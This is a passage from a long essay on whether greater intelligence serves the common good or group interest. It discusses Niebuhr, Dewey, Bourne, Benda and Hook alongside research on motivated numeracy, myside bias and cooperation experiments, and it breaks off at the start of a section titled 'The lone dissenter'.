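The critics' conclusion can follow even if people aren't hostile to outsiders. A voter might give a compatriot's gain a weight of 0.5 and a foreigner's a weight of 0.2. She wishes foreigners well and would gladly help them if her country lost nothing by it. But whenever she has to choose, she will prefer a benefit to a compatriot over one twice as large for a foreigner. A country of such voters could do a great deal of harm abroad without hating anyone, which is close to what Niebuhr feared from patriotism.

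## Does more intelligence lead people to the common good, or only serve their group?

A voter who gives a foreigner's gain less than half the weight of a compatriot's might care more about foreigners if she learned how they live and what her country's policies do to them. Or she might use that knowledge to get better terms for her own country, as C4 predicts. In the 1930s, Reinhold Niebuhr and John Dewey, who were both on the political left and wanted a more equal society, argued about which to expect.

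### The hope that knowledge would end conflict

The French mathematician Condorcet wrote one of the most confident statements of this hope, *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from a revolutionary government that wanted to arrest him. The book divides history into ten stages, the last still to come. Condorcet believed that people obey tyrants because they hold false beliefs, which printing and public schooling would gradually destroy. He expected inequality to shrink, both between nations and within them, and thought people would come to see war as a terrible crime.

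American social scientists of the 1920s and 1930s had a more technical version of the same hope. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), Niebuhr quoted the social psychologist Kimball Young, who wanted to settle conflicts between groups by rationally reconditioning people's attitudes. Niebuhr also criticized the sociologist Hornell Hart, who advised the two sides to confer and moderate their demands. He quoted Dewey as well, who found it incredible that people who had mastered physical invention would give up when faced with more important human problems.

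Niebuhr thought all three blamed ignorance for conflicts that came mainly from self-interest. Britain had recently invited Indian leaders to London to discuss their country's future, and he asked how much Britain would have offered them if Indians had not first refused to cooperate with its rule.

### Intellectuals at war

The First World War had already shown that educated people may support their own side in a war. In October 1914, ninety-three German writers and teachers published a defence of their country's war effort, which horrified American professors. Less than three years later, many of the same professors were calling for war themselves. Randolph Bourne, an American essayist who opposed the war, tried to explain why in *The War and the Intellectuals* (1917).

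He observed that intellectuals in each country had found a noble reason to fight. The Germans were fighting to save their culture from barbarism, the French to defend international honour, the Russians to rescue a small state, and the Americans to save the world from subjugation. The two sides can't both have been right to fight each other, so on at least one side many learned people were using their learning to defend a bad cause.

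Bourne's explanation only partly fits C4. He wrote that intellectuals in the countries already at war merely had to justify what their governments were doing, while American intellectuals began as neutrals and were free to search for the truth. In his account, enthusiasm for the war began among the richer classes of the Atlantic seaboard, who had business and social ties with Britain and France. Farmers and workers remained apathetic. The professors and writers took up the cause of the upper class and led the rest of the country into war, so they at first served a class rather than the nation.

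Their motives also included concern for strangers. Bourne noted that the suffering in Belgium moved people who had never cared about labour conflicts or excluded races at home. He also thought they were tired of uncertainty. "The intellect craves certitude", he wrote, and neutrality had kept them weighing both sides for years, while war gave them something to do.

Bourne opposed the war and offered no figures. Someone who thinks the United States was right to fight could see the same events as educated people persuading an indifferent country to help Belgium.

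Ten years later, the French writer Julien Benda made a more general complaint in *The Treason of the Intellectuals* (1927). He called his time the age of the intellectual organization of political hatreds. People had always hated other nations, races and classes, but now scholars and writers were giving each hatred a doctrine that let its followers believe they had history and science on their side. Benda thought this made the hatreds more coherent and persistent. His examples included the French nationalists Maurice Barrès and Charles Maurras.

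According to Benda, earlier thinkers had seldom stopped people from doing evil, but had at least kept them from honouring it. He accepted that intellectuals could take part in politics, and he admired Émile Zola for defending Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom a French court martial had wrongly convicted of treason, because Zola had acted for justice and not for a nation or class. If Benda was right, intelligence does not always serve the aims of a person's group. But his view of the past was probably too favourable, since learned churchmen had preached the Crusades.

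### What Niebuhr thought reason could do

Bromwich writes in *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* that Niebuhr was a pastor in Detroit from 1915 to 1928 and supported Ford workers' efforts to organize. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, Niebuhr wrote that nature gives people some sympathy for others, and that good teaching can extend it.

He also thought reason could make people fairer. Someone who reasons can see that other people's needs resemble their own, and may then feel uneasy about claiming a privilege they would deny to others. They can also trace the distant effects of their actions. A shareholder, for example, might learn how a factory treats its workers.

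Reason can also undermine the powerful. In an unreflective society, even the people rulers exploit may revere them. When people begin to examine the rulers' claims, the privileged lose some of their prestige and confidence, and the poor demand more. Niebuhr expected this to lead to conflict. He thought justice between large groups always depends partly on power, however good the arguments for it are.

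So Niebuhr didn't accept C3 in its strictest form. He believed reason could correct people's aims, but not reliably when their own interests were at stake. A mill owner who studies economics may learn that low wages are making his workers ill, but he may also find better arguments for keeping wages low. Niebuhr expected people with more power than others to try to keep it and to justify this with the most plausible arguments they could devise.

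He thought nations have even more trouble being fair than individuals do. Neighbours can see what each other needs, but most citizens never meet the foreigners whom their government's decisions affect. Nations are also bad at criticizing themselves, because the public often mistakes critics for traitors.

### How unselfish citizens make a selfish nation

Niebuhr's best-known argument, from his chapter on nations, is that "the unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations" (quoted in Bromwich). Loyalty to a nation is generous compared with loyalty to a family or village, since it can lead people to make sacrifices for millions of strangers, and so it attracts their unselfish impulses. But the more completely they devote themselves to their nation, the less they criticize it, and its leaders can then use their power without moral restraint.

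Imagine a country of ten million people who care equally about themselves and all their compatriots, but not at all about foreigners. Their government proposes a dam that would earn each citizen $10 a year but cost two million people downstream, in the next country, $500 a year each. The citizens count a gain of $100 million a year and ignore a loss of $1 billion, so they all vote for the dam.

Ten million selfish people would also have voted for the dam, since each would get $10. But they would be reluctant to risk their lives when the neighbours came to destroy it, whereas the devoted citizens would volunteer. The devoted citizens' unselfishness therefore makes their country more dangerous. Intelligence adds to the danger, because smarter engineers would find more rivers to dam and smarter lawyers would find ways around the treaties.

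Niebuhr believed that patriotic loyalty is partly selfish. A man who wants power and prestige but can't get them for himself may enjoy his country's power as if it were his own. Niebuhr described the result as a "combination of unselfishness and vicarious selfishness".

Wanting to feel superior through one's group could explain some behaviour that devotion alone does not. The boys in Tajfel's experiment sometimes gave their own group less money to put it further ahead of the other group, which someone who only wanted his group to do well would not do. But the boys may simply have treated the task as a contest.

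Because citizens want to sacrifice for something good, governments have to offer them more than national advantage. Bromwich quotes Niebuhr as saying that a nation goes to war only if it can show that its interests are in danger, but can continue the war only by proving that something much greater is at stake. After the United States defeated Spain in 1898, President William McKinley reportedly told a group of clergymen that he had prayed about the Philippines and concluded that America had a duty to take the islands and educate their people. Niebuhr cited this as an example of national hypocrisy. Bourne's professors were useful because they supplied this kind of higher purpose.

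### Does the argument require permanent egoism?

Niebuhr's critics often attacked his belief that human egoism is permanent. In *Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics*, an essay for the magazine *Partisan Review*, the philosopher Morton White (1956) rejected Niebuhr's claim that sin is historically inevitable. He particularly objected to statements about egotism "in any possible society". Niebuhr had said that every page of history confirms the doctrine of original sin, the Christian teaching that all people are born with a tendency to do wrong. But even if every society so far has been egotistic, that doesn't prove every possible society would be. According to Modern Age, Niebuhr later regretted using the term "original sin" but still believed what he had said about self-love.

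Much of his argument survives without that belief:

| Niebuhr's claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Unselfish citizens can make a selfish nation | People care more about compatriots than about foreigners |
| Able citizens can make such a nation more harmful | The same, in a world where nations' interests conflict |
| Privileged groups rarely give up power when asked | People put themselves, their families or their class first |
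| People enjoy their nation's power as a substitute for their own | Many people have a frustrated wish for power |
| No society will ever overcome group egoism | Egoism is permanent |

The mill owner, for example, might live modestly and keep wages low so that he can leave a healthy business to his children. His workers would be no better off than if he wanted the money for himself.

C5 is only the claim that conditioning does not *usually* lead people to act for the common good, so critics can defend it without the last claim in the table. The first two claims alone are a serious problem for the hopeful argument. Schools could make children less selfish, as claimed in A3, and thereby give the country more devoted soldiers. To promote the common good, schools would need to make children care more about outsiders.

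Whether group egoism is permanent matters more for what education could eventually achieve. If people will always want to feel powerful through their group, teachers can at best restrain group egoism. But if that wish depends on social conditions, as Dewey thought many supposed instincts did, a different society might have much less of it.

### Dewey's reply

Dewey answered his critics in *Intelligence and Power* (1934). He conceded that it is easy to ridicule anyone who thinks intelligence has much influence on society, since despotic power, custom and mass illusion have had far more. But he argued that this was a reason to try intelligence, because the other methods had produced the present state of the world. Even if faith in intelligence were an illusion, he added, it might be better than the illusions people had relied on before. In a footnote, he quoted Niebuhr's own statement that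 the truest religious visions are illusions that may partly come true if people believe in them resolutely.

This is an argument from desperation, as Dewey more or less admitted. The failure of other methods doesn't show that intelligence would succeed. He had a more substantial argument from the history of science.

Niebuhr said that physical scientists only had to overcome ignorance, while social scientists face powerful people who benefit from the way things are. Dewey called this a naive view of history. He thought the dominant classes had also been the main force behind the traditions that physical science had to overcome, and that science won because other social interests, which were growing stronger, supported it. Dewey gave no examples, but navigators and manufacturers had practical uses for new knowledge regardless of the Church's view.

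Dewey drew the general lesson that "Intelligence has no power per se." It becomes powerful only when it joins with what people already want and are trying to get. He thought David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions, exaggerated but was closer to the truth than the rationalists. But wherever there is a struggle, there are other interests besides the dominant one. Dewey asked whether groups already fighting for change would do better to adopt experimental intelligence or to turn the old methods of force and propaganda against their opponents.

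Dewey held that people learn how a society works by trying to change it and observing the results, much as scientists learn by manipulating things. This is what he meant by experimental intelligence, rather than studying society first and acting afterwards. He complained that Niebuhr had used a passage saying this to accuse him of ignoring class conflict. Dewey pointed out that he had named economic interests as the main obstacle to better education.

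Dewey ended by claiming that the past use of intelligence "for narrow ends and in behalf of class interests" was a reason to value it highly. He was right that this record shows intelligence is effective. If bankers and generals have benefited from it, trade unions might too. But the record doesn't show that intelligence favours broad ends over narrow ones. A union that plans its strikes well may win higher wages at the expense of poorer workers outside the union. On Dewey's own account, intelligence serves whatever interest it is combined with, so his reply doesn't refute C4 unless some of those interests are broad.

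Many intellectuals of 1917 said they had to support the war to influence how the government fought it and what kind of peace followed. Bourne doubted that supporters could control the war any better than opponents could, and compared them to a child trying to stop a mad elephant from its back rather than from the ground. Dewey had supported American entry, and Bourne, once his admirer, attacked him by name later that year.

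In 1934, however, Dewey recommended an alliance with people who were challenging the established powers. They had more to gain than a wartime government from finding out whether their policies worked, and less power to silence an adviser who told them a policy had failed, though they still might not want to hear it.

### Intelligence, force and bargaining

Dewey's defenders in *Partisan Review* tried to clear up a confusion about force. White admitted that Dewey's later writings tended to equate an intelligent solution with a peaceful one, and that Niebuhr could fairly criticize him for this. But White distinguished this tendency from Dewey's broader view that people should use scientific method to determine which means will achieve their ends. Someone who accepts the broader view can conclude that a strike, or even a war, is necessary, and White asked how else anyone could decide.

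The philosopher Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, had made a similar point thirteen years earlier. Hook (1943) quoted a passage from *The Educational Frontier*, a 1933 book to which Dewey had contributed, that described the experimental philosophy as pacifist where peaceful measures seem likely to work and revolutionary where they don't. According to the same passage, people can use intelligence fully and freely only in a society that has abolished the class interests opposed to social experiments. This concedes a good deal to Niebuhr, because if those interests have to go first, people must start using intelligence under conditions that prevent its full use.

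In *New Failure of Nerve*, Hook also explained how scientific method might serve more than one side. It exposes the interests behind people's claims by examining the causes and consequences of those claims. It can also help people build institutions in which they use the best available knowledge to negotiate and compromise. Hook thought Niebuhr had nothing comparable to offer. He argued that knowing no claim is completely justified is not much use if we need to know *how far* each of two competing claims is justified.

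The dam case shows what Hook's approach could achieve. If the people downstream pay $200 million a year to stop the dam, each of them loses $100 instead of $500, and each citizen upstream gets $20 instead of $10. The citizens upstream would accept this deal even if they didn't care about the people downstream. Intelligence can therefore sometimes serve everyone's welfare without changing anyone's aims, by finding an agreement that both sides prefer to a fight.

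But this agreement forces the people downstream to pay their neighbours not to harm them. If they were too poor to pay, the citizens would build the dam. Better knowledge of the losses downstream wouldn't stop the citizens, because they don't care about them. The people downstream would then need another form of power, such as an international court or a threat to cut off trade. So Niebuhr's point about power still holds, but the example also shows why he was wrong if he thought that better knowledge would do little good.

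Hook said his method could make people safer but not completely safe, and he did not promise an end to conflict. A writer in Partisan Review (2003) traces his optimism to Condorcet, but Hook described the world in which people have to enlarge their freedom as "precarious and tragic".

### Do the oppressed need partisans?

Rice (1993) argues that Dewey and Niebuhr shared more insights than either of them realized. *John Dewey, Reinhold Niebuhr, and democratic virtue* (Morris, 2012) argues that both can be read as holding that capitalism and democracy make irreconcilable demands on a person's character. Both wanted workers to have more power, but they disagreed about what state of mind would help workers get it.

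Niebuhr's argument in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* has roughly five steps.

1. Privileged groups rarely give up their advantages because someone has persuaded them to.
2. Weaker groups therefore have to put pressure on them, for example through strikes, boycotts and votes.
3. Pressure works only if many people take risks and keep going when they seem to be losing.
4. People do this only if they believe in the justice of their cause and its chances of success more firmly than an impartial study would warrant.
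5. So weaker groups need partisan conviction to win justice.

Reinhold Niebuhr wrote that morale requires dogmas, symbols and "emotionally potent oversimplifications". If he was right, the critics' argument has a gap between C4 and C5. Intelligence might make people more efficient partisans, but some of them might do more for the common good than neutral observers.

The campaign against segregated buses in Montgomery, Alabama, supports the first two steps. When Black residents began their boycott in December 1955, they asked only for courteous treatment, some Black drivers, and a rule that would let Black passengers keep their seats when the bus filled up, not for an end to segregation. The city and the bus company refused. The boycott continued for more than a year, until a Supreme Court decision ended segregation on the buses. Arguments before judges therefore contributed to the result,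 but polite requests had achieved very little.

Bromwich reports that Niebuhr's *Moral Man and Immoral Society* was an early and crucial influence on Martin Luther King. In it, Niebuhr speculated that the emancipation of Black Americans probably depended on non-violent resistance of the kind Gandhi used in India. He thought such resistance deprived opponents of their belief that they were merely defending peace and order.

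Step 4 is more doubtful. Suppose a strike would cost each worker $200 in lost pay and has a 30 per cent chance of winning each of them $1,000. If everyone joins, each can expect to gain $300, so the strike is worthwhile. But one worker's decision to join would hardly affect the outcome, so a selfish worker would stay on the job and hope that the others won. The strikers therefore need enough loyalty to share the risk, but they don't need to overestimate their chances or believe anything else false.

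If the chance of winning were only 10 per cent, the expected gain would be $100 and the strike would not pay. Selfish workers might then join only if they were overconfident. Such a strike could still do good if later strikers learned from its failure how to win, or if it frightened other employers into raising wages. But workers who cared about those later strikers might join even with a realistic view of their own chances. Niebuhr's claim is most plausible when the odds are bad and few people are willing to make sacrifices for a future they may not see.

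Hook once called the moral judgements of the socialist movement "class truths", but he gave up the phrase after seeing Stalinists extend it to sciences as remote from politics as mathematics, and Nazis speak of "racial truths". He also thought it was tactically unwise, because workers need farmers, intellectuals and the middle classes as allies, and the movement would not win them over by suggesting that its values are valid only for workers. He advised the movement to present its programme as an objective solution to problems that other people had too.

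Dewey feared that if people bring about change without intelligence, even revolutionary change, the results will be bad and much of the work will have to be redone. This is especially likely when leaders promote simplifications they don't believe themselves. Followers who have learned not to question them will find it hard to notice when the leaders begin to serve their own interests.

People can also take one side while caring impartially about everyone. A doctor at an accident gives all her attention to the passenger who is bleeding without caring less about the others. Similarly, someone may work entirely for one side because it has suffered the greater wrong. Zola's defence of Dreyfus was partisan only in this sense. Others may join the same campaign because they care only about their own group. Both kinds of supporter can help bring about a just result, but if the group later gains power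 and mistreats someone else, only the impartial supporters have a reason to object.

Niebuhr put a war to emancipate a nation, race or class in a different moral category from the use of force to keep others down. Partisans cannot easily apply this distinction to themselves, because nearly every group can find a grievance. When German troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, many people could see it as the correction of an unjust peace treaty. Bromwich remarks that "You would think it so if you wanted to think it so." To tell a just cause from an excuse, people have to examine the evidence and listen to those on the other side. Partisans therefore need some of the detachment that Niebuhr thought would weaken them, at least when choosing a cause and judging what their side is doing.

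Niebuhr tried to count the losses on both sides. He admired Gandhi, but pointed out that the Indian boycott of British cotton left children in Manchester undernourished. He supported American intervention against Hitler, and in 1946 he signed a statement by American churches that called the surprise bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible", while conceding that they might well have shortened the war.

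## Do people who reason better become more partisan?

The professors of 1917 were clever and took sides, but many less clever people took the same sides, so their example doesn't show that cleverness made them partisan. To test C4, researchers need to compare people who differ in reasoning ability. If people use their intelligence to defend what their group already believes, good reasoners in opposed groups should disagree about disputed facts more than poor reasoners do, because they are better at finding grounds for those beliefs.

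American surveys seem to fit this prediction. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) cite surveys in which Democrats and Republicans with more education, scientific knowledge or numerical skill disagreed more about climate change, fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But surveys don't show why. The reason could be that educated people also read more about politics, and Democrats and Republicans read different things.

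### Skin cream and handguns

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to decide between two explanations of such disagreements. One is that much of the public can't follow scientific evidence. If so, people who are better at it should disagree less. The other is *identity-protective cognition*, interpreting evidence so as to keep the beliefs that mark a person as a member of their group. One voter's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion differs from their group's may lose friends or even work. Each person therefore has a reason to agree with their own group, although everyone suffers if policies rest on false beliefs. If this explanation is right, more skilled people should disagree more, because they have the same motive as everyone else and are better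 at finding interpretations that fit their group's beliefs.

The researchers recruited 1,111 American adults in 2013 and gave them nine problems that measured *numeracy*, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw the results of a fictional study and had to say what they showed. In one version, the study tested a new cream for skin rashes. Yu and Opfer (2024), who reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

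| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who didn't. Of the 298 users, 223 (75 per cent) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (84 per cent). The cream can seem to work if you look only at the counts, because far more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more users than non-users got better (223 against 107). But the study had more than twice as many users as non-users, so the proportions are the right comparison. In a second version, the researchers kept the same numbers but swapped the column headings, so that users were more likely to get better.

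Two further versions used these numbers for a study of gun control. The rows were now cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were cities where crime had fallen and cities where it had risen. When 223 was under "decrease in crime", the ban seemed at first glance to work, but the correct answer was that crime was more likely to rise in cities with a ban than in cities without one. A liberal Democrat might stop at the first impression, while a conservative Republican had a reason to check the numbers. Swapping the column headings gave the Democrat the reason to check instead.

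Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, people with high numeracy did better and party made no difference. Even so, only those in about the top tenth for numeracy reached 75 per cent correct. In the gun-control versions, that group reached only 57 per cent.

To see how skill and party combined, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had solved seven of the nine numeracy problems with people who had solved three. These are the estimated advantages of the more numerate people in reading the gun-control table, in percentage points:

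| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer didn't suit their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

The two figures on the right are small enough to be due to chance. Numeracy helped people of both parties mainly when the correct answer supported their politics, so the more numerate partisans disagreed more. People whose politics the data supported were more likely to answer correctly than those whose politics the data contradicted, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 among people with high numeracy. Researchers call this pattern *motivated numeracy*.

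More numerate people corrected the tempting mistake when they disliked the conclusion it led to, but tended to leave it alone when they liked the conclusion. The pattern therefore doesn't mean that skill made anyone worse at reading the table. The gap grew by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true increase could have been very small.

Kahan and colleagues thought people reason this way only about some issues. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, because no party has made a belief about antibiotics a sign of membership. The researchers thought the remedy was to keep beliefs about other facts from becoming signs of membership, and they didn't expect better training in critical reasoning to be enough.

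### Repeating the experiment

Later attempts to find the same pattern have mostly failed. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 people. Yu and Opfer say it found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of politics, while Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), call the result mixed. Stagnaro's group counted six failures, three studies with mixed results, and one successful replication by an independent team, in Australia.

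Kahan and Peters had objected that the samples in earlier failed replications were too small or didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original experiment, and checked beforehand with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable. They kept the same numbers in the table and assigned each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

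People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, so they did show partisan bias. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not people liked the answer. On gun control, the original topic, the bias even appeared smaller among more numerate people. It was 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, although this difference could be due to chance.

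The new experiment is better evidence than the original because its sample was larger and its result held across several topics. In the original, skilled partisans disagreed more because skill helped them only when they liked the answer. In the new one, skill helped them either way, so both parties came closer to the truth and the gap between them stayed about the same.

The partisan bias itself doesn't always appear. In a 2022 study, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, even though the subjects were bitterly political in the United States.

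### Beliefs that look like loyalty

Another problem with the original experiment is that someone who misreads a table in their party's favour may just find the other answer hard to believe, rather than be protecting their place in the party.

Kahan used a different task in an experiment published in 2013, which Tappin and colleagues describe. Participants took a test of reflective thinking. Kahan told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left thought the test more valid when told that those who accept climate change score higher, and people on the right when told that sceptics do. This difference in ratings was greatest among the participants who scored highest on the test.

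People can distrust a test that favours their opponents because of what they already believe, without being loyal to a party. Suppose a woman has met a dozen climate sceptics and found them all careless thinkers. If she hears that sceptics do best on a test of careful thinking, she will doubt the test, as she would doubt a thermometer that read 40 degrees in the snow. She would do so even if she belonged to no party and nobody would ever learn her opinion. The sceptics she has met may not be typical, but she is relying on her experience rather than defending her group. Party members tend to share beliefs and sources of information, so researchers who compare parties can easily mistake the effect of a belief for the effect of loyalty.

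Two people can also respond perfectly to the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a message says that a certain statement is true, and such messages are right two times in three. Jane begins 60 per cent sure of the statement. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, she should now be this sure:

(0.6 × 2/3) ÷ (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.75

If two people see evidence that is twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, someone who began 60 per cent sure of the claim should rise to 75 per cent, and someone who began 20 per cent sure should rise to 33 per cent. They started 40 points apart and are now almost 42 points apart, though neither has made a mistake, so continued disagreement is not enough to show bias.

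Tappin and colleagues used this formula as a standard of fairness. In the first of two studies, about 500 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true, received a message of this kind about each one, and later rated the statements again. Half the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking gave final ratings closer to what the formula required, and showed little sign of being more politically biased.

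That result counts against the idea that clever people are generally less willing to learn from unwelcome evidence. But the evidence was a single word with a known reliability, so a partisan skilled at finding flaws in an opponent's study could not have used that skill.

In *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), the same three researchers used a task like Kahan's but accounted for people's existing factual beliefs. Political identity still affected how people reasoned. More sophisticated thinkers were no more influenced by it than others, but they tended to be more influenced by what they already believed.

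Yu and Opfer found something similar in an online study of 1,000 Americans. Numeracy strengthened the effect of people's opinions about whether gun control reduces crime, but not the effect of their politics. It also strengthened the effect of their expectations about a new skin cream, which some expected to help and others expected to make rashes worse. Skin cream isn't a partisan issue, so group loyalty is an unlikely explanation.

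These analyses were unplanned, and participants did no better overall than if they had been guessing, so the finding needs to be replicated. It also doesn't rule out group influence, since people may have learned their beliefs about guns from their party. Someone who sincerely believes what his party taught him can serve it well without wanting to protect his membership. But he is more likely to change his mind in response to new information than someone who cares more about belonging than about the truth.

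Yu and Opfer also tried showing each row of the table as a coloured line divided in proportion to the numbers. This raised accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent and helped people about equally regardless of their politics. Some errors that benefit a party are just arithmetic errors, which a clearer display can reduce without changing anyone's loyalties.

### Does intelligence reduce bias towards one's own side?

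*Myside bias* is the tendency to find, test and judge evidence in ways that favour one's existing opinions. It also applies to opinions that have nothing to do with a group, such as a cook's belief that salted water boils faster. We might expect intelligent people to be less prone to it, since they are better at spotting bad arguments.

Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one study, people criticized experiments more harshly when the results contradicted their opinions, and those with greater verbal ability did so just as much as others. According to *What intelligence tests miss*, an article in the British Psychological Society's magazine that draws on the same research, the bias is virtually independent of intelligence in university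 samples. Students are a fairly select group, so the relationship could be stronger in the whole population.

Intelligent people can see flaws in their own side's arguments if they look for them, but this ability doesn't seem to make them want to look.

But people sometimes learn from unwelcome evidence even when they criticize it harshly. Tappin and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee read about research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. They judged the research more negatively than men did, and more negatively than women who drank little coffee. Yet they became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

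Recent studies disagree about whether knowledge reduces partisan bias. In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026) asked Germans to judge factual claims about climate and energy, and about migration and security. Some correct answers suited the left, such as that Arctic summer ice covered about a third more area in 1980 than it does now. Others suited the right, such as that an electric car takes more energy to build than a petrol car. Anyone who was better at one kind of question than the other counted as biased. In two studies, of 446 and 1,359 people, the researchers found that this bias was distinct from both education and political knowledge.

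The measure can't fully separate bias from patchy knowledge. For example, a glaciologist who has never thought about car factories would score as biased to the left. But the bias was moderately consistent across the two subjects, which is harder to explain by what someone has studied.

*Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* (2026) had a more encouraging result. Students read texts that gave both sides of a scientific controversy, and researchers measured which side they paid attention to and which side they later argued for. Students who knew more about the subject showed less bias on both measures, and so did students with more developed ideas about how science reaches conclusions. This doesn't prove that teaching students these things would make them fairer, because fair-minded students may be more eager to learn them.

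By contrast, *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025), a review of research on people who know and think a lot about politics, describes them as especially likely to reason towards the conclusions they prefer. One possible reason for the difference is that people seldom learn much about politics unless they care who wins, so their knowledge may not be what makes them partisan. The review also mentions motives that can work against bias, such as scientific curiosity and the wish to be a good citizen. These motives are not forms of intelligence, and people could learn them.

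### Why clever players cooperate

Experiments on cooperation seem to support the hopeful side. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into otherwise very similar groups with higher or lower intelligence test scores. Members then played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so each player's choices could affect how a partner behaved later. An early version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), reports that both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose until it was almost complete in the higher-scoring groups, and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

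The players didn't need to care about each other for this to happen. Suppose each player gets $2 in a round if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. After each round, there is a three in four chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the game.

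- If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × $2 = $8.
- If you defect from the start, you can expect $3 in the first round and $1 in each of the three others you expect to play, or $6.

A completely selfish player should therefore cooperate, but only a player who thinks beyond the first round will see why. If the chance of another round were below one half, a selfish player would do better by defecting. This fits Proto and colleagues' finding that intelligence had a strong effect in games where a quick gain leads to a later loss. Intelligence seems to have helped people see what was in their own interest.

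This is still good for the players. It supports Hook's view that intelligence can help people reach agreements that benefit both sides, even if neither becomes less selfish. Two countries that share a fishing ground might similarly preserve the fish because both would benefit.

But the game leaves out everyone except the players. In a laboratory, the experimenter provides the extra money, so nobody minds if the players take as much as they can. Outside the laboratory, somebody else may have to pay. Suppose the players own the only two petrol stations in a remote town, and each dollar in the example stands for $1,000 of weekly profit. They cooperate by keeping prices high, and defect by undercutting each other. If both cooperate, they earn $4,000 a week between them instead of $2,000, and the town's drivers pay the difference. The drivers would be better off if the owners were too short-sighted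 to cooperate.

The same goes for larger groups. Soldiers who trust each other fight better, whether they are defending a country or invading one. Even an agreement between groups covers only those who can offer something or retaliate. The two fishing countries have no such reason to spare a third country with no navy, or to leave fish for people who aren't born yet.

Intelligent players may also cooperate less when they know how intelligent their partners are. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because players with higher scores trusted partners with lower scores less. The researchers also used a game in which both players gain by making the same choice, but each prefers a different one. When the difference in payoffs was small, the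 more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred, which made agreement harder. Many groups think outsiders are less able than their own members, and they may trust outsiders less for the same reason.

### More biased, equally biased or more effective?

C4 could mean that intelligence makes people more biased towards their group, that it doesn't make them less biased, or that it makes them better at getting whatever they want.

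The evidence that group loyalty makes better reasoners more partisan is now weak. Many experiments seemed to support the idea, but they often didn't separate the effect of group loyalty from that of existing beliefs, and the best attempt to replicate the best-known experiment did not find the effect. Skilled reasoners may give more weight to what they already believe, but that is different from giving more weight to what their group wants them to believe.

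The second version has much better support. In the large replication, people did better when the correct answer was one they welcomed, and this advantage was about the same at every level of numeracy. Research on myside bias supports the same conclusion. These findings are evidence against the idea that intelligence by itself makes people fair. Fairness might still be taught separately, though, since a bias that doesn't depend on intelligence might depend on curiosity, habit or upbringing.

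The critics' argument depends on the third version, and experiments with tables provide little evidence about it because they measure what people believe, not what they achieve. A partisan can be efficient without being biased about the facts, and bias is usually a handicap. A campaign manager who believes her own party's propaganda, for example, will spend money in the wrong districts. If intelligence makes people more accurate about disputed facts, as Stagnaro and colleagues found, it may also make them more dangerous opponents.

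Better reasoning may also make people easier to agree with, depending on what they disagree about. Most Americans on both sides of the handgun debate want less crime. If they all read the evidence correctly, some would find they had been supporting the wrong policy for their own purposes, and could change their minds without giving up anything they valued. The citizens who wanted to dam their neighbours' river wouldn't change their minds this way, because their dispute with the people downstream wasn't about the facts.

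## Can a person formed by one society act for people outside it?

The citizens who want to dam their neighbours' river would have to care about the people downstream to give up the plan for their sake. One view of conscience implies that they can't, because it holds that our sense of obligation is only the pressure of our own group, which we have learned to feel even when nobody is watching. On this view, foreigners can't praise, shame or exclude us, so we feel that we owe them something only if our own group wants us to.

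If conscience is nothing but group pressure, nobody's conscience can extend beyond what their group wants. This would be a stronger objection to the hopeful view than C5, which allows that an upbringing might occasionally lead someone to act for everyone's good.

### The lone dissenter

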